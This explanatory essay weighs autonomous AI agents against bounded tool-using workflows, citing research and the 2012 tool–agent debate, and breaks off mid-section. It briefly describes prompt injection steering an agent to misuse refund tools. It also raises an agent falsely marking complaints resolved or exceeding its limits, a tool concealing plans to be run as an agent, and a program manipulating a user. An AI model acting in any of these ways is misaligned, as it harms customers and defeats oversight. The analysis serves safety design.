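# Autonomous agents or bounded tool use: the trade-offs in deploying AI

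## What separates an autonomous agent from a bounded tool-using system?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies connect these models to other software so that the text a model produces can start a web search, change a file or send a payment. Whoever connects them must decide how much the system may do before a person steps in. The options range from autonomous agents to bounded tool use. An autonomous agent is an AI system that is given a goal and chooses its own sequence of actions, with little or no human approval along the way. In bounded tool use, people fix the steps, tools, permissions or approval points in advance. The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system and sets its permissions. The two may be the same company.

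### Calls, workflows and loops

The simplest arrangement is a single model call. A person or program sends the model text, and the model returns text. Nothing more happens unless the caller acts on the answer, so the caller chooses the next step.

A call can still involve tools. The deployer gives the model a list of functions, each with a description ("look up an order by its number"), and the model may return a request to run one of them with particular values. Separate software, called the harness, reads the request and either carries it out or refuses. The harness also gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and the harness together as the agent, so the same model in two different harnesses makes two different systems. It treats everything the agent acts on (files, applications, records, messages) as the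 agent's workspace.

A fixed workflow makes several model calls in an order that people wrote beforehand. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for software builders, describes the common patterns. In prompt chaining, each call works on the output of the last, and ordinary code can check the result in between. For example, one call writes an outline, code checks it against the criteria, and the next call writes the document. In routing, a call sorts the incoming message into a category, and the program sends each category down its own path. In parallelisation, several calls run at once, either on separate parts of a job or on the same question so that the program can take a vote. The model's output may decide which branch runs, but a programmer wrote every branch in advance.

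In an agent loop the model chooses. The harness sends it a goal and a list of tools. The model returns an action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record, and the whole record goes back to the model for the next choice. This continues until the model returns a final answer in place of an action. The standard form goes by the name ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", because the model writes out some reasoning before each action. Nobody knows at the start how many turns a job will take, so builders often add a stopping condition such as a maximum number of turns. ("Chooses" is shorthand throughout. It means that the model's output determines what happens next, and it implies nothing about intention.)

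Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the loop a formal version. Write $o_t$ for what the system observes at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the action it then takes. Leaving out the rewards that matter in training, the history is

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

and the system draws its next action from a probability distribution $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ that the model supplies. In a fixed workflow, code supplies the order of the steps and the model only fills in their content. Two things follow for the loop. The same goal can produce different sequences of actions on different runs. And anything in the history, including an email that the system read ten turns ago, can change what it does next.

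### The settings of independence

A system's independence is how much it may decide and do before a person must act. It consists of several settings, one of which, who decides the order of the steps, separates a workflow from an agent loop. A deployer can keep that setting fixed and still change the others a great deal.

One difference is reach, meaning which tools and data the system can touch. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls this "agency" and distinguishes it from "autonomy", the extent to which the system operates without user involvement. In the paper's example, a system that runs all day in the background with nobody watching, but whose only tool is a calculator, has a lot of autonomy and very little agency. A system that can use a browser, a terminal and a file system but keeps stopping to ask its user has a lot of agency and very little autonomy.

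Systems also differ in whether anyone can undo their actions. A clerk can delete a draft email but cannot recall a sent one. A deployer can make more actions reversible by running the system in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the system from affecting anything outside it. If the system deletes every file in the sandbox, the deployer can reset it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 agent products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found sandboxing or similar isolation in nine. One of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, works in a hosted virtual computer with limited network access.

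Deployers also set how many steps a system runs before a person checks its work. They usually do this with an approval prompt, a request that a person allow or refuse one action before the system takes it. Its placement varies by product. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, some command-line coding agents ask before they edit a file or run a command, while some browser agents ask only at high-risk moments such as logins and payments. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the deployed systems it surveyed ran ten steps or fewer before a human intervened.

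The last setting is how long the system runs. Xu and colleagues call this persistence and define it by when the system's responsibility for a job ends. Some jobs end when the system delivers an answer or tested code. Others stay open through approvals, waiting periods and later events, and the system must track what remains to be done. Many business products start work whenever an email arrives or a database entry changes, with no person present. An off-switch matters more for these products than for a chat window. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products they studied, but none for four that execute tasks autonomously.

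Stein, Cihon and colleagues group the settings more coarsely in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*. They score a system on impact and oversight by reading the code around the model, without running it.

### One refund, three designs

Suppose a customer asks an online shop to refund her $80 blender, which arrived cracked. The shop could build any of three systems to handle such a request.

| Setting | (a) Draft for a clerk | (b) Set sequence with a cap | (c) "Resolve the complaint" |
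|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the steps | The clerk | The programmer, in advance | The model, turn by turn |
| Reach | Reads the order and the returns policy | Reads the order; pays refunds up to $100 | Orders, courier tracking, stock, refunds, vouchers, email |
| Undoing a mistake | The clerk discards the draft | The shop must recover a payment | The shop must recover a payment or withdraw a promise |
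| Steps before a person looks | One | All of them, unless a check fails | All of them, unless the shop adds approval prompts |
| Running time | Seconds | Seconds | Until the complaint closes, perhaps days |

In design (a), the harness gathers the message, the order record and the returns policy and makes one model call. The model returns a draft offering a refund, and a clerk edits it, sends it and pays the refund. This is the only design in which a person judges every case before anything happens. The clerk may know that the whole batch of blenders was faulty, or remember that this customer has reported four cracked blenders since March. But cases have to wait when the clerk is away. The draft may also misstate the policy, and a clerk who has approved two hundred good drafts may have stopped reading them. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open problem for any design that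 relies on approvals.

Design (b) is a fixed workflow. One model call sorts the message into "refund request", "technical question" or "other". For a refund request, code looks up the order and checks that the purchase is less than 30 days old and the amount is below $100. If both checks pass, code pays the refund and a second model call writes the confirmation. If either fails, the case goes to a clerk. This system works at three in the morning, and the shop can list every type of action it will ever take before launch, which would not include a $5,000 refund.

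A bounded system fails on cases that the programmer did not foresee. If the customer adds that she would prefer a replacement by Saturday, the system has no branch for that and may refund her anyway. If the first call classifies her message as a "technical question", she gets a troubleshooting guide. A badly written rule causes the same error for every customer until somebody notices, and the cap limits the size of each refund but not the number of refunds.

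Design (c) is an agent loop. The system gets the customer's message, a set of tools and the instruction to resolve the complaint. It might check the stock, find that the blender has sold out, offer the next model up at the same price, wait for her answer, place the order and book a courier to collect the broken one. Nobody specified that sequence in advance, and neither of the other designs could complete it without a person.

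The same freedom lets the system take actions the shop would have refused. It might refund the entire order when only the blender broke, promise a delivery date that the warehouse cannot meet, or mark the complaint as resolved because that was the quickest way to close it. If it opens the wrong order record on the second turn, every later turn builds on the mistake. The customer's message is also part of the history, so hidden text ordering a $500 payment might steer what the system does next. This is called prompt injection, in which text placed in material an AI system reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. All three designs read the customer's text. In (a) a hostile message can spoil a draft, in (b) it can at most send the case down one of the existing branches, and in (c) it could override the shop's instructions and direct the use of any tool on the list.

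The shop can cap refunds in design (c) too. If the refund tool itself rejects any sum above $100, the model cannot issue a larger refund through that tool, whatever its reasoning. An instruction not to exceed $100 is much weaker, because it is only one more input to the model's choice. A deployer who wants the flexibility of the loop can therefore keep it and restrict what the model can reach, which actions need approval, or how long it runs.

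### Why the word "agent" has no agreed definition

Whether design (b) counts as an agent depends on the definition. In a February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic called an agent "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". By that definition, (b) and (c) are both agents because they can pay out money through software. The definition suits Anthropic's position as a model provider, which can see which tools its customers' systems call but has a limited view of how customers build those systems and can't reliably group separate requests into one session.

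The other kind of definition is based on goals and self-chosen steps. Anthropic's own guide, fourteen months older, reserves "agent" for systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage", so by that test (b) is a workflow. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents Anthropic's definition alongside OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". OpenAI's wording also suggests self-direction but leaves "independently" undefined.

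Lassiter and Bent trace inconsistent use of the word "agent" in computer science back to the 1970s. According to Feng and colleagues, a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counts as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would seem to include a thermostat. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, used the word for independent actors that each have their own goal within a shared space of actions, according to *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes an "AI agent", a single system that uses tools to reach goals, from "agentic AI", several coordinated agents that work over longer periods with little supervision.

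Staufer and colleagues set entry requirements for their index rather than pick a definition. A product had to make at least three tool calls on its own without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, choose its own tools, and handle under-specified requests across related tasks. The programmer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of "agent", has suggested that the word "may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition to be useful jargon". That may be true among programmers, but Lassiter and Bent still found no standard definition in September 2026.

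From here on, "autonomous agent" has the second meaning, a system with a goal that chooses its own steps. The definition by tools puts (b) and (c) in the same class, but deployers have to choose between them. The distinction between (b) and (c) is also close to the one people debated in 2012 as "tool" versus "agent". It is not perfectly sharp. For example, in one pattern, a central model splits a job into subtasks that nobody listed beforehand and hands them to other models. Anthropic's guide classifies this pattern as a workflow, though the central model is plainly choosing some of the steps.

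### A scale of autonomy

Researchers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles, and the car industry has its own levels of driving automation. Of the recent scales for AI agents, the one by Feng and colleagues is among the easiest to apply because it depends only on the user's role. They show how that role changes by running one request through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

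| Level | The user is | What happens to the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on demand and completes code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature to pursue. The user can comment and pause it but cannot take over. |
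| 4 | Approver | The agent returns only for passwords, blockers it cannot clear, and sign-off on consequential choices. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and has an emergency off-switch, nothing else. |

Since only the user's role changes from row to row, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the model's capability. A very capable system can operate at level 1 if its builder makes it wait for instructions.

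The proposed test for assigning a level fits that claim less well. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on down the scale until it passes. The level at which it passes is the agent's level. An agent that never consults anyone but often fails would therefore rate below level 5, so the assigned level depends partly on capability.

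Others have adopted the scale, including the TrustX framework and Staufer and colleagues, who include Feng. The index by Staufer and colleagues shows how much the level of autonomy can vary within one product. It puts ordinary chat at level 1 and the "deep research" mode of the same kind of product at levels 3 to 5. ChatGPT Agent, which asks before a checkout, is rated 2 to 4, and Perplexity's Comet browser, which proceeds without asking, is rated 4 to 5.

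The refund designs fit the scale unevenly. Design (a) is level 1, and (c) is level 4 or 5 depending on its approval prompts. Design (b) is hard to place because nobody at the shop takes part while it runs, which looks like level 5, yet its model plans nothing. Staufer and colleagues meet the same difficulty with business platforms, where a person sets the triggers, actions and guardrails by hand and the finished product then runs at up to level 5 with nobody present. A level therefore measures how much a person is involved while the system works, not who chose the steps. The scale also assumes that a single user issues the request and oversees the work, but in the refund case the customer asks and the shop's clerk approves.

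## Why were autonomous agents expected to displace tools?

People argued over tools and agents long before language models could carry out tasks such as issuing refunds. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on the forum LessWrong, writing for himself and not for GiveWell. The institute was a small non-profit that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute simply assumed such a machine would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool, and that a tool would be much safer.

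Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. In Karnofsky's general account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then displays A, with its likely consequences and the main alternatives, while the agent carries A out. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can build a system that performs only the calculation.

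This idea is narrower than bounded tool use. It includes the refund system that drafts a reply for a clerk, but not the fixed workflow that automatically pays refunds below $100.

Karnofsky claimed that people could inspect a tool's predictions and test them before anything irreversible happened. If the tool needed more data, its output could include a request and the reason for it, and people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. His forecast was that the tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all software can run as a tool.

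He had heard the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore whatever safety theory the institute produced, so the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. He may be right, but this doesn't show that tools would survive competition with agents.

### What the tool leaves undecided

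Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, thought Karnofsky's plain-English description hid most of the difficulty. His *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) pointed to four parts that nobody had specified: how the program works out what its user wants, how it predicts consequences, how it searches for plans, and how it explains the winning plan.

No program can examine every possible plan for curing a disease, so it relies on shortcuts, and the plan it returns depends on those shortcuts as well as on the goal. Explaining the plan is no easier than finding it. If a chess program recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the true answer is a tree of billions of positions. A person who can't check the reasoning has to take the advice on trust, so requiring human approval adds little protection.

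The designers might respond by scoring plans on how well the user understands them. But the program would then choose its words for their effect on the user. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program does nothing except display a report that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and ends his life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

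Karnofsky then made a more exact proposal based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent devised by Marcus Hutter. He suggested computing AIXI's best policy without running it. A fixed program would print the policy and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the goal until the policy looked safe, carry it out by other means, and automate more as their confidence grew. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's goals are defined over its own sensory inputs and that its internal models could represent the world in any form. Nobody yet knew how to give it a goal about the outside world, let alone read its plan.

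Yudkowsky established that a review is useful only to the extent that the reviewer can judge what is on the screen. But none of this shows that an agent is safer than a tool, because an agent has the same four unspecified parts and nobody checks its plan.

He also denied that software asks for permission by default. A computer reallocates memory without showing a message, and a car changes its fuel mix without the driver's approval. People notice the programs that present suggestions because those programs have a screen. In other software, engineers had usually found human advice too costly or too unhelpful to wait for.

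### The economic claim

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, turned that observation into a general forecast. Most of the essay's examples predate large language models. The economic half of the argument is that buyers want a result, such as arriving at a destination, and tools give them a substitute, such as driving directions. Having a person approve each step adds delay and cost, and that burden grows as the machine improves. Gwern therefore predicts that competitors who remove the person will win.

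The growing burden follows from Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process. If a person accounts for a share $h$ of the time a job takes and the machine's part becomes $s$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. Say a job takes an hour, of which a person spends six minutes on approvals. When the machine becomes ten times faster, the job takes 11.4 minutes and the person accounts for more than half of it. At a hundred times faster, the person accounts for about 92%. Gwern's own case is high-frequency trading, in which programs place orders within tiny fractions of a second. A firm whose human overseer took up half the decision time could never do better than double its speed.

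Keeping a person involved may make the results worse as well as slower. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players mostly selected among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. People who rely on a system also lose the skill to correct it, like drivers who follow GPS directions without looking at the road.

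The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to the time a single job takes. A shop with a thousand refund requests can let the system work on other cases while a clerk reviews the first. The clerk can also check the finished work, or a sample, instead of every step. A ten-minute wait would hardly bother a customer seeking a refund, though it would ruin a high-frequency trader.

A reviewer also earns something by catching errors. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, $c$ the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, $L$ the loss from each one, and $k$ the cost of the review, including delay and good actions wrongly refused. Keeping the reviewer pays when

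$$p\,c\,L > k$$

Gwern's examples give reason to expect $p$ and $c$ to fall as the machine improves, and in chess both fell nearly to zero. But $L$ can rise, because deployers tend to give more capable systems larger jobs. Mistakes in chess also do little harm, since the player learns the result within hours and loses only a game.

Aviation is a harder case for the argument than Gwern allows. He notes that human error causes most airline accidents and doubts that pilots add to safety on balance. But accident statistics leave out the crashes that pilots prevented, and airlines still put pilots in the cockpit. The essay does acknowledge that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once "may slow or stop" adoption, but adds that the pressure to adopt will always be there. That forecast is hard to refute because it gives no date or rate. It is more useful as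 a guide to where machines will replace people first, which is in work where seconds matter, mistakes do little harm and the reviewer can't improve on the machine.

### The technical claim

The other half of the essay's argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as quicker to market. If so, even a company that wants only good answers would have reason to build an agent.

Gwern gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do everything a tool does, because it can decline to act and just report. It therefore does better where acting helps and equally well where acting is useless. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when to hold back. This condition matters in practice because the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while a deployer has to choose between two actual systems, and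 the actual agent may not have learned to hold back.

Most of the essay argues from cases in which a system benefits from making its own choices. Depending on the case, the system chooses which part of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on, how to design the network, or which experiment to run next.

A learner that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose a cutoff is hidden between 0 and 1, and each test reveals whether a given point lies above or below it. A learner that receives random points needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ of them to locate the cutoff to within $\varepsilon$. A learner that picks its own points can test the middle of the remaining interval each time and needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. For an accuracy of one in a thousand, the first learner needs roughly a thousand tests and the second needs about ten.

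Choosing which actions to try matters even more when success is rare. Gwern imagines a dataset of random robot-arm movements, which would probably contain no successful grip, so a system that only studied the dataset would have nothing to learn from. A system that tries a movement, sees how close it came and tries a better one can find a successful grip.

The clearest historical case is AlphaGo, the Go program built by Google's DeepMind. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human players, then had it play against itself. Self-play improved it from professional strength to better than any human, partly by producing positions that had never appeared in human games.

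Practice helps an agent with long tasks by letting it learn to recover from mistakes. A system trained only to imitate people has seen few of the situations that follow a mistake, because competent people avoid them. After one error, it is in an unfamiliar situation, where further errors are more likely. Gwern cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnall showing that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the error.

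Gwern concedes that all this is harder to build and can need much more computation, and he calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. The bigger weakness in his argument is that he defines "action" too broadly. He counts attention, the mechanism by which a network weights some parts of its input more than others, as an action. Every current chatbot uses attention, but a chatbot with no tools can't send an email. The program that finds the cutoff chooses its own tests, but Karnofsky could have accepted it as a tool without changing his definition, because he asked only that a person decide whether to carry out the final plan.

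AlphaGo has the same ambiguity. It learned by acting, but only inside a simulated game. Once trained, it could display its preferred move and leave a person to place the stone. Gwern's evidence is therefore good support for training systems by letting them act, but much weaker support for letting the trained system act without approval. A deployer can train a system this way and still require a person to approve its actions, although the economic pressure to remove that person would remain.

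One of his examples does involve the outside world. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning to account for how its recommendations affected the user later. A lead researcher called it the largest single launch improvement in two years. The system still only recommended videos, but because millions of viewers followed its recommendations, there was fairly little difference between advising and acting.

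### The best plan may be to use the tool as an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2014) reached the same conclusion with an argument that does not involve a competitor. He describes a planning tool as having to find the best use of everything its controller has, which includes money, energy, influence and the tool itself. If the tool is very capable, the most effective plan for almost any goal will include running it as an agent with that goal. The plan might do this without making it explicit, for example by arranging for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

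Despite the title, the main argument requires only a search for effective plans that includes the tool among the available resources, not a tool that wants anything. Armstrong goes further by suggesting that a tool might conceal this part of its plan. Its scoring would have to favour misleading people, which the basic argument does not establish.

Readers objected that a tool told to do something finite and stop would stop. The reply was that telling a system to suggest a plan and stop does not limit what the plan contains. One participant pointed out that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. Google Maps behaves this way because it can output only routes, a restriction that does not apply to a system that can output programs and business plans. The discussion did not settle how far a toy example applies to real systems.

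Somebody still has to adopt the plan. People turned language models into agents by giving them tools and running them in a loop, and they did so because the advantages were obvious, without a hidden scheme to persuade them. Armstrong's argument mostly adds to the economic one. A deployer can keep a rule against letting the system act, but the system's advice may continue to include good reasons to relax it.

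### The case for staying bounded

Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* is the most direct challenge to the forecast. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that broad capability can come from a large collection of AI services rather than one general agent. Each service would have a defined task and limited time and resources. One might design a circuit, a second test it and a third look for security flaws, with people choosing among the results.

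Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), had already objected, in a passage Gwern quotes, that an economy contains too many tasks to write special software for each, and that the tasks would change before anyone finished. Drexler replied that developing new services is itself a task that services can perform, so AI would speed up AI development without any single system rewriting itself.

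Drexler expected some services to be agents but, in Gwern's summary, thought narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. His position is harder to defend when a central model decides turn by turn which service to call next, because the services together then form an agent loop, even if each one is limited. It holds up best where the central model proposes a plan with an end point and people or fixed code approve the stages. Such a system still incurs the delay that Amdahl's law predicts.

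Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors proposed a different restriction in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities. Ordinary language models are trained first to imitate human text and then to please human raters. The paper traces much of the danger to those two aims, which a Scientist AI would not have.

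Karnofsky's tool is defined by leaving out the execution step, whereas Bengio and his co-authors want to remove the source of agent-like behaviour during training. Gwern had thought the possibility of such behaviour arising inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could act as an agent after being trained only to predict text.

The Scientist AI's proposers accept that agents might be very useful, and they expect other people to build them. They therefore propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail, among other things. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and the harness would block the action if the estimate were too high. This partly answers the economic objection, because a program can review an action far faster than a person can.

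Gwern's technical claim is a more serious problem for the Scientist AI proposal. A system that explains data but never chooses an experiment learns more slowly than one that does. A Scientist AI could recommend the most informative experiment and leave people to run it, as Karnofsky suggested for his tool, but it would have to wait for them each round. The 2025 paper is a design and a research plan, so it could not show that such a system keeps pace with agents at a similar cost. Yudkowsky's old question also applies, because a guardrail's estimate is useful only if somebody has correctly specified what counts as harm. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the programme.

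*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, argues that the more control people hand over to a system, the greater the risks to people, but it doesn't offer a competing forecast. It opposes building systems that can write and run new code without constraints set in advance. In one of its examples, from 1980, American computers reported about two thousand incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered that the alarm was false by checking it against other sources.

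Mitchell and her colleagues accept that agents offer flexibility and efficiency, and they do not object to systems that act within limits. Their recommendation covers only fully autonomous agents and would not affect most products on sale. The usual reply is that somebody will build fully autonomous agents regardless, which could be true even if nobody should. Readers made this prediction in 2012 under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of his argument. One of them answered that nobody seemed to have built a cobalt bomb, but conceded that such a weapon takes massive infrastructure while an agent might take only knowledge.

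### How the forecasts fared

By 2016 Karnofsky had largely changed his mind about the tool approach. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled that he had once thought the tool–agent distinction was a likely reason why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the risks. When he met more of them, he found that they had no such argument. His fuller account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), adds the technical reasons that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but less than before.

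Events then unfolded in an order that neither side had expected. The models that first showed broad ability learned by predicting text from a fixed collection. They could answer questions on law, medicine and programming without having chosen their data or run experiments. Anyone who had inferred from Gwern's essay that general ability would come only with agents was wrong. Karnofsky's forecast looked accurate for a while. As late as May 2025, Helen Toner (2025) could write in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* that nearly all AI systems worked as tools, with the user opening an app, asking a question, reading the answer and closing the app.

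The mechanism he proposed held up less well than his forecast. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, with no list of scored actions for people to inspect. Toner, a specialist in AI policy, repeats the researchers' saying that such systems are "grown, not built". Yudkowsky was right to doubt that the explanation would come automatically. But he had treated working out what the user wants as one of the major unsolved problems, and models trained on text turned out to handle ordinary requests fairly well.

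Human approval also proved a weak check during training, in a more ordinary case of Yudkowsky's chess problem. Developers improved their models by having people rate the answers, and Gwern notes that the raters readily accepted text that was fluent but wrong, as well as text they didn't know enough to check.

The next stage of development supported Gwern's argument. Developers began to train language models by reinforcement learning, first on problems that take many steps of reasoning and then on tasks that require using software. The model makes an attempt, an automatic test or a grader scores the result, and training makes successful sequences of steps more likely. Toner reported that the gains from predicting more text seemed to be slowing, while researchers inside the companies thought they had only begun to scale reasoning and agent training. AlphaGo had also learned first by imitation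 and then by practice.

This supports the claim that systems learn more by acting, but gives less support to the further claim that they would take over the design of their own training. Toner mentions a Google system that used language models to speed up the training of a Gemini model by 1%, and an engineer's estimate that Anthropic's Claude had written about 80% of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. These are real contributions to building AI, but in 2025 every leading language model was still based on the transformer, a network design that human researchers published in 2017.

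Drexler's forecast was also only partly right. General models became the foundation of the industry, rather than thousands of separately built narrow ones, which is closer to what Bostrom expected. But companies often sell those models inside harnesses that give them one job, a few tools and a limit on what they may do, which makes the products much like the services Drexler described.

Competition was expected to remove the human, and the commercial push towards independence did arrive. Toner describes very strong incentives to build systems that take on long, complicated tasks with little review, and expects such systems to appear if they are feasible and nobody intervenes. But many of the systems that Pan and colleagues and Staufer and colleagues examined still stop and wait for a person. A survey of one period can't show whether those stops are a lasting choice or will disappear.

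## Do agents beat fixed workflows when the steps are known in advance?

Gwern's proof covers only ideal systems. A fair test of real ones gives an agent and a workflow the same model and tools, and changes only how the order of the steps is decided. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) knew of no published data from building such systems for many tasks in a common harness, so they spent about six weeks producing some.

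### Nineteen tasks with the same tools

The tasks come from public benchmarks and include reading financial tables, computing medical scores, planning trips and serving retail customers. For each task, one of the authors wrote a fixed workflow as an ordinary Python program. Some of its tools were plain code, such as a calculator. Others called a language model on only part of the case, for example to extract the relevant measurements from a patient's notes. The agent was a ReAct loop with the same tools. Both systems ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, and the authors scored them on cases they had not used to tune the workflows.

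| Task | Workflow: share correct | Loop: share correct | Workflow: cost per 100 cases | Loop: cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| Medical records | 0.87 | 0.69 | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Basketball league rules | 0.61 | 0.59 | $1.49 | $2.95 |
| Retail customer service | 0.52 | 0.56 | $4.75 | $7.03 |
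| Date questions | 0.84 | 0.93 | $0.28 | $0.99 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.64 | 0.56 | $0.70 | $1.66 |

The workflow scored higher on 12 of the 19 tasks and cost less on all of them. Its lead in accuracy is very uneven, though, with more than half of it coming from FinQA and income tax. Without those two tasks, the averages would be about 0.64 for the workflow and 0.60 for the loop. Several other gaps are too small to mean much. The loop won the retail test by two conversations out of 54, and the workflow won on basketball rules by one case out of 46. The loop won more convincingly on the date questions, where it got nine more right out of 100.

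### Why the workflow came out ahead

Kumar and colleagues found the loop fragile because its tool calls often failed. In a loop, the model must write every call with the right values, while in a workflow ordinary code can do most of that. Software has since removed some of these failures. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) re-ran a 2024 test of office tasks and had models return each call in a structured format instead of free text, which eliminated the formatting errors that had dominated the earlier results. Correctly formatted calls can still contain wrong values, such as the wrong customer number.

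The loop costs more largely because the model rereads its instructions, tool descriptions and history at every turn. If the instructions and descriptions take up $B$ tokens (a token is a piece of text about four characters long) and each turn adds $r$ more, then a job of $n$ turns makes the model read

$$nB + \frac{r\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens. In *WorkBench Revisited*, $B$ is about 7,000. If each turn adds 500 tokens, a ten-turn job comes to 92,500 and a twenty-turn job to 235,000. A workflow that sends each call a short extract avoids most of this.

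The workflow's biggest advantage was probably Kumar and colleagues' knowledge of the tasks. They also tried having the model write a complete program for each case before any tool ran. This fixes the order in advance, as a workflow does, but it averaged only 0.49, below the loop's 0.56, so deciding the steps early doesn't explain the workflow's lead. A single model call with no tools and a hand-tuned prompt matched the loop's average, and much of its gain over a default prompt came from instructions that described a procedure to follow. On income tax it scored 0.55, which beat the workflow too.

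In the main comparison, the loop ran on a default prompt assembled from its tool descriptions, without the advice built into the workflows. With that advice, it might have closed some of the gap. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested a similar change on a GPT-5.4 agent across 80 command-line tasks, telling it to research, plan, implement and verify in that order. At high reasoning effort, the agent solved five tasks it had failed without the instruction and failed two it had solved. At low effort, it solved no more tasks than without the instruction and cost 56% more. But this advice was generic, while the workflows in the main comparison contained rules for particular tasks.

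Better tools also helped the loop. On eight of the tasks, Kumar and colleagues replaced the hand-written tools with ones that a model had derived from records of earlier runs. The loop then averaged 0.54, against 0.55 for the hand-built workflow, but it cost $11.17 per 100 cases, while the workflow cost $0.49. These figures need some caution, because the paper gives the original loop's score on murder mysteries as 0.62 in one table and 0.48 in another, but presents them as the same result. Still, the workflow's advantage in cost looks much more reliable than its advantage in accuracy.

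An agent loop may be less consistent than a workflow even when the two perform equally well on average. *FlowScout* (2026) reports that its workflows, which are generated from feedback on test runs, had 62% less relative variation in scores than a ReAct loop. The loop's scores vary more because it can split up the same request differently each time.

### Structure without knowledge of the task

If knowledge of the task is what helps, a fixed structure without that knowledge shouldn't help much. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent loop with six systems that divide a job among several agents with different roles. In one of the six, the agents debate their candidate answers before the system chooses between them. Every system used GPT-4.1 with the same set of available tools and attempted all 3,302 problems three times, in areas such as mathematics,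 reading and coding.

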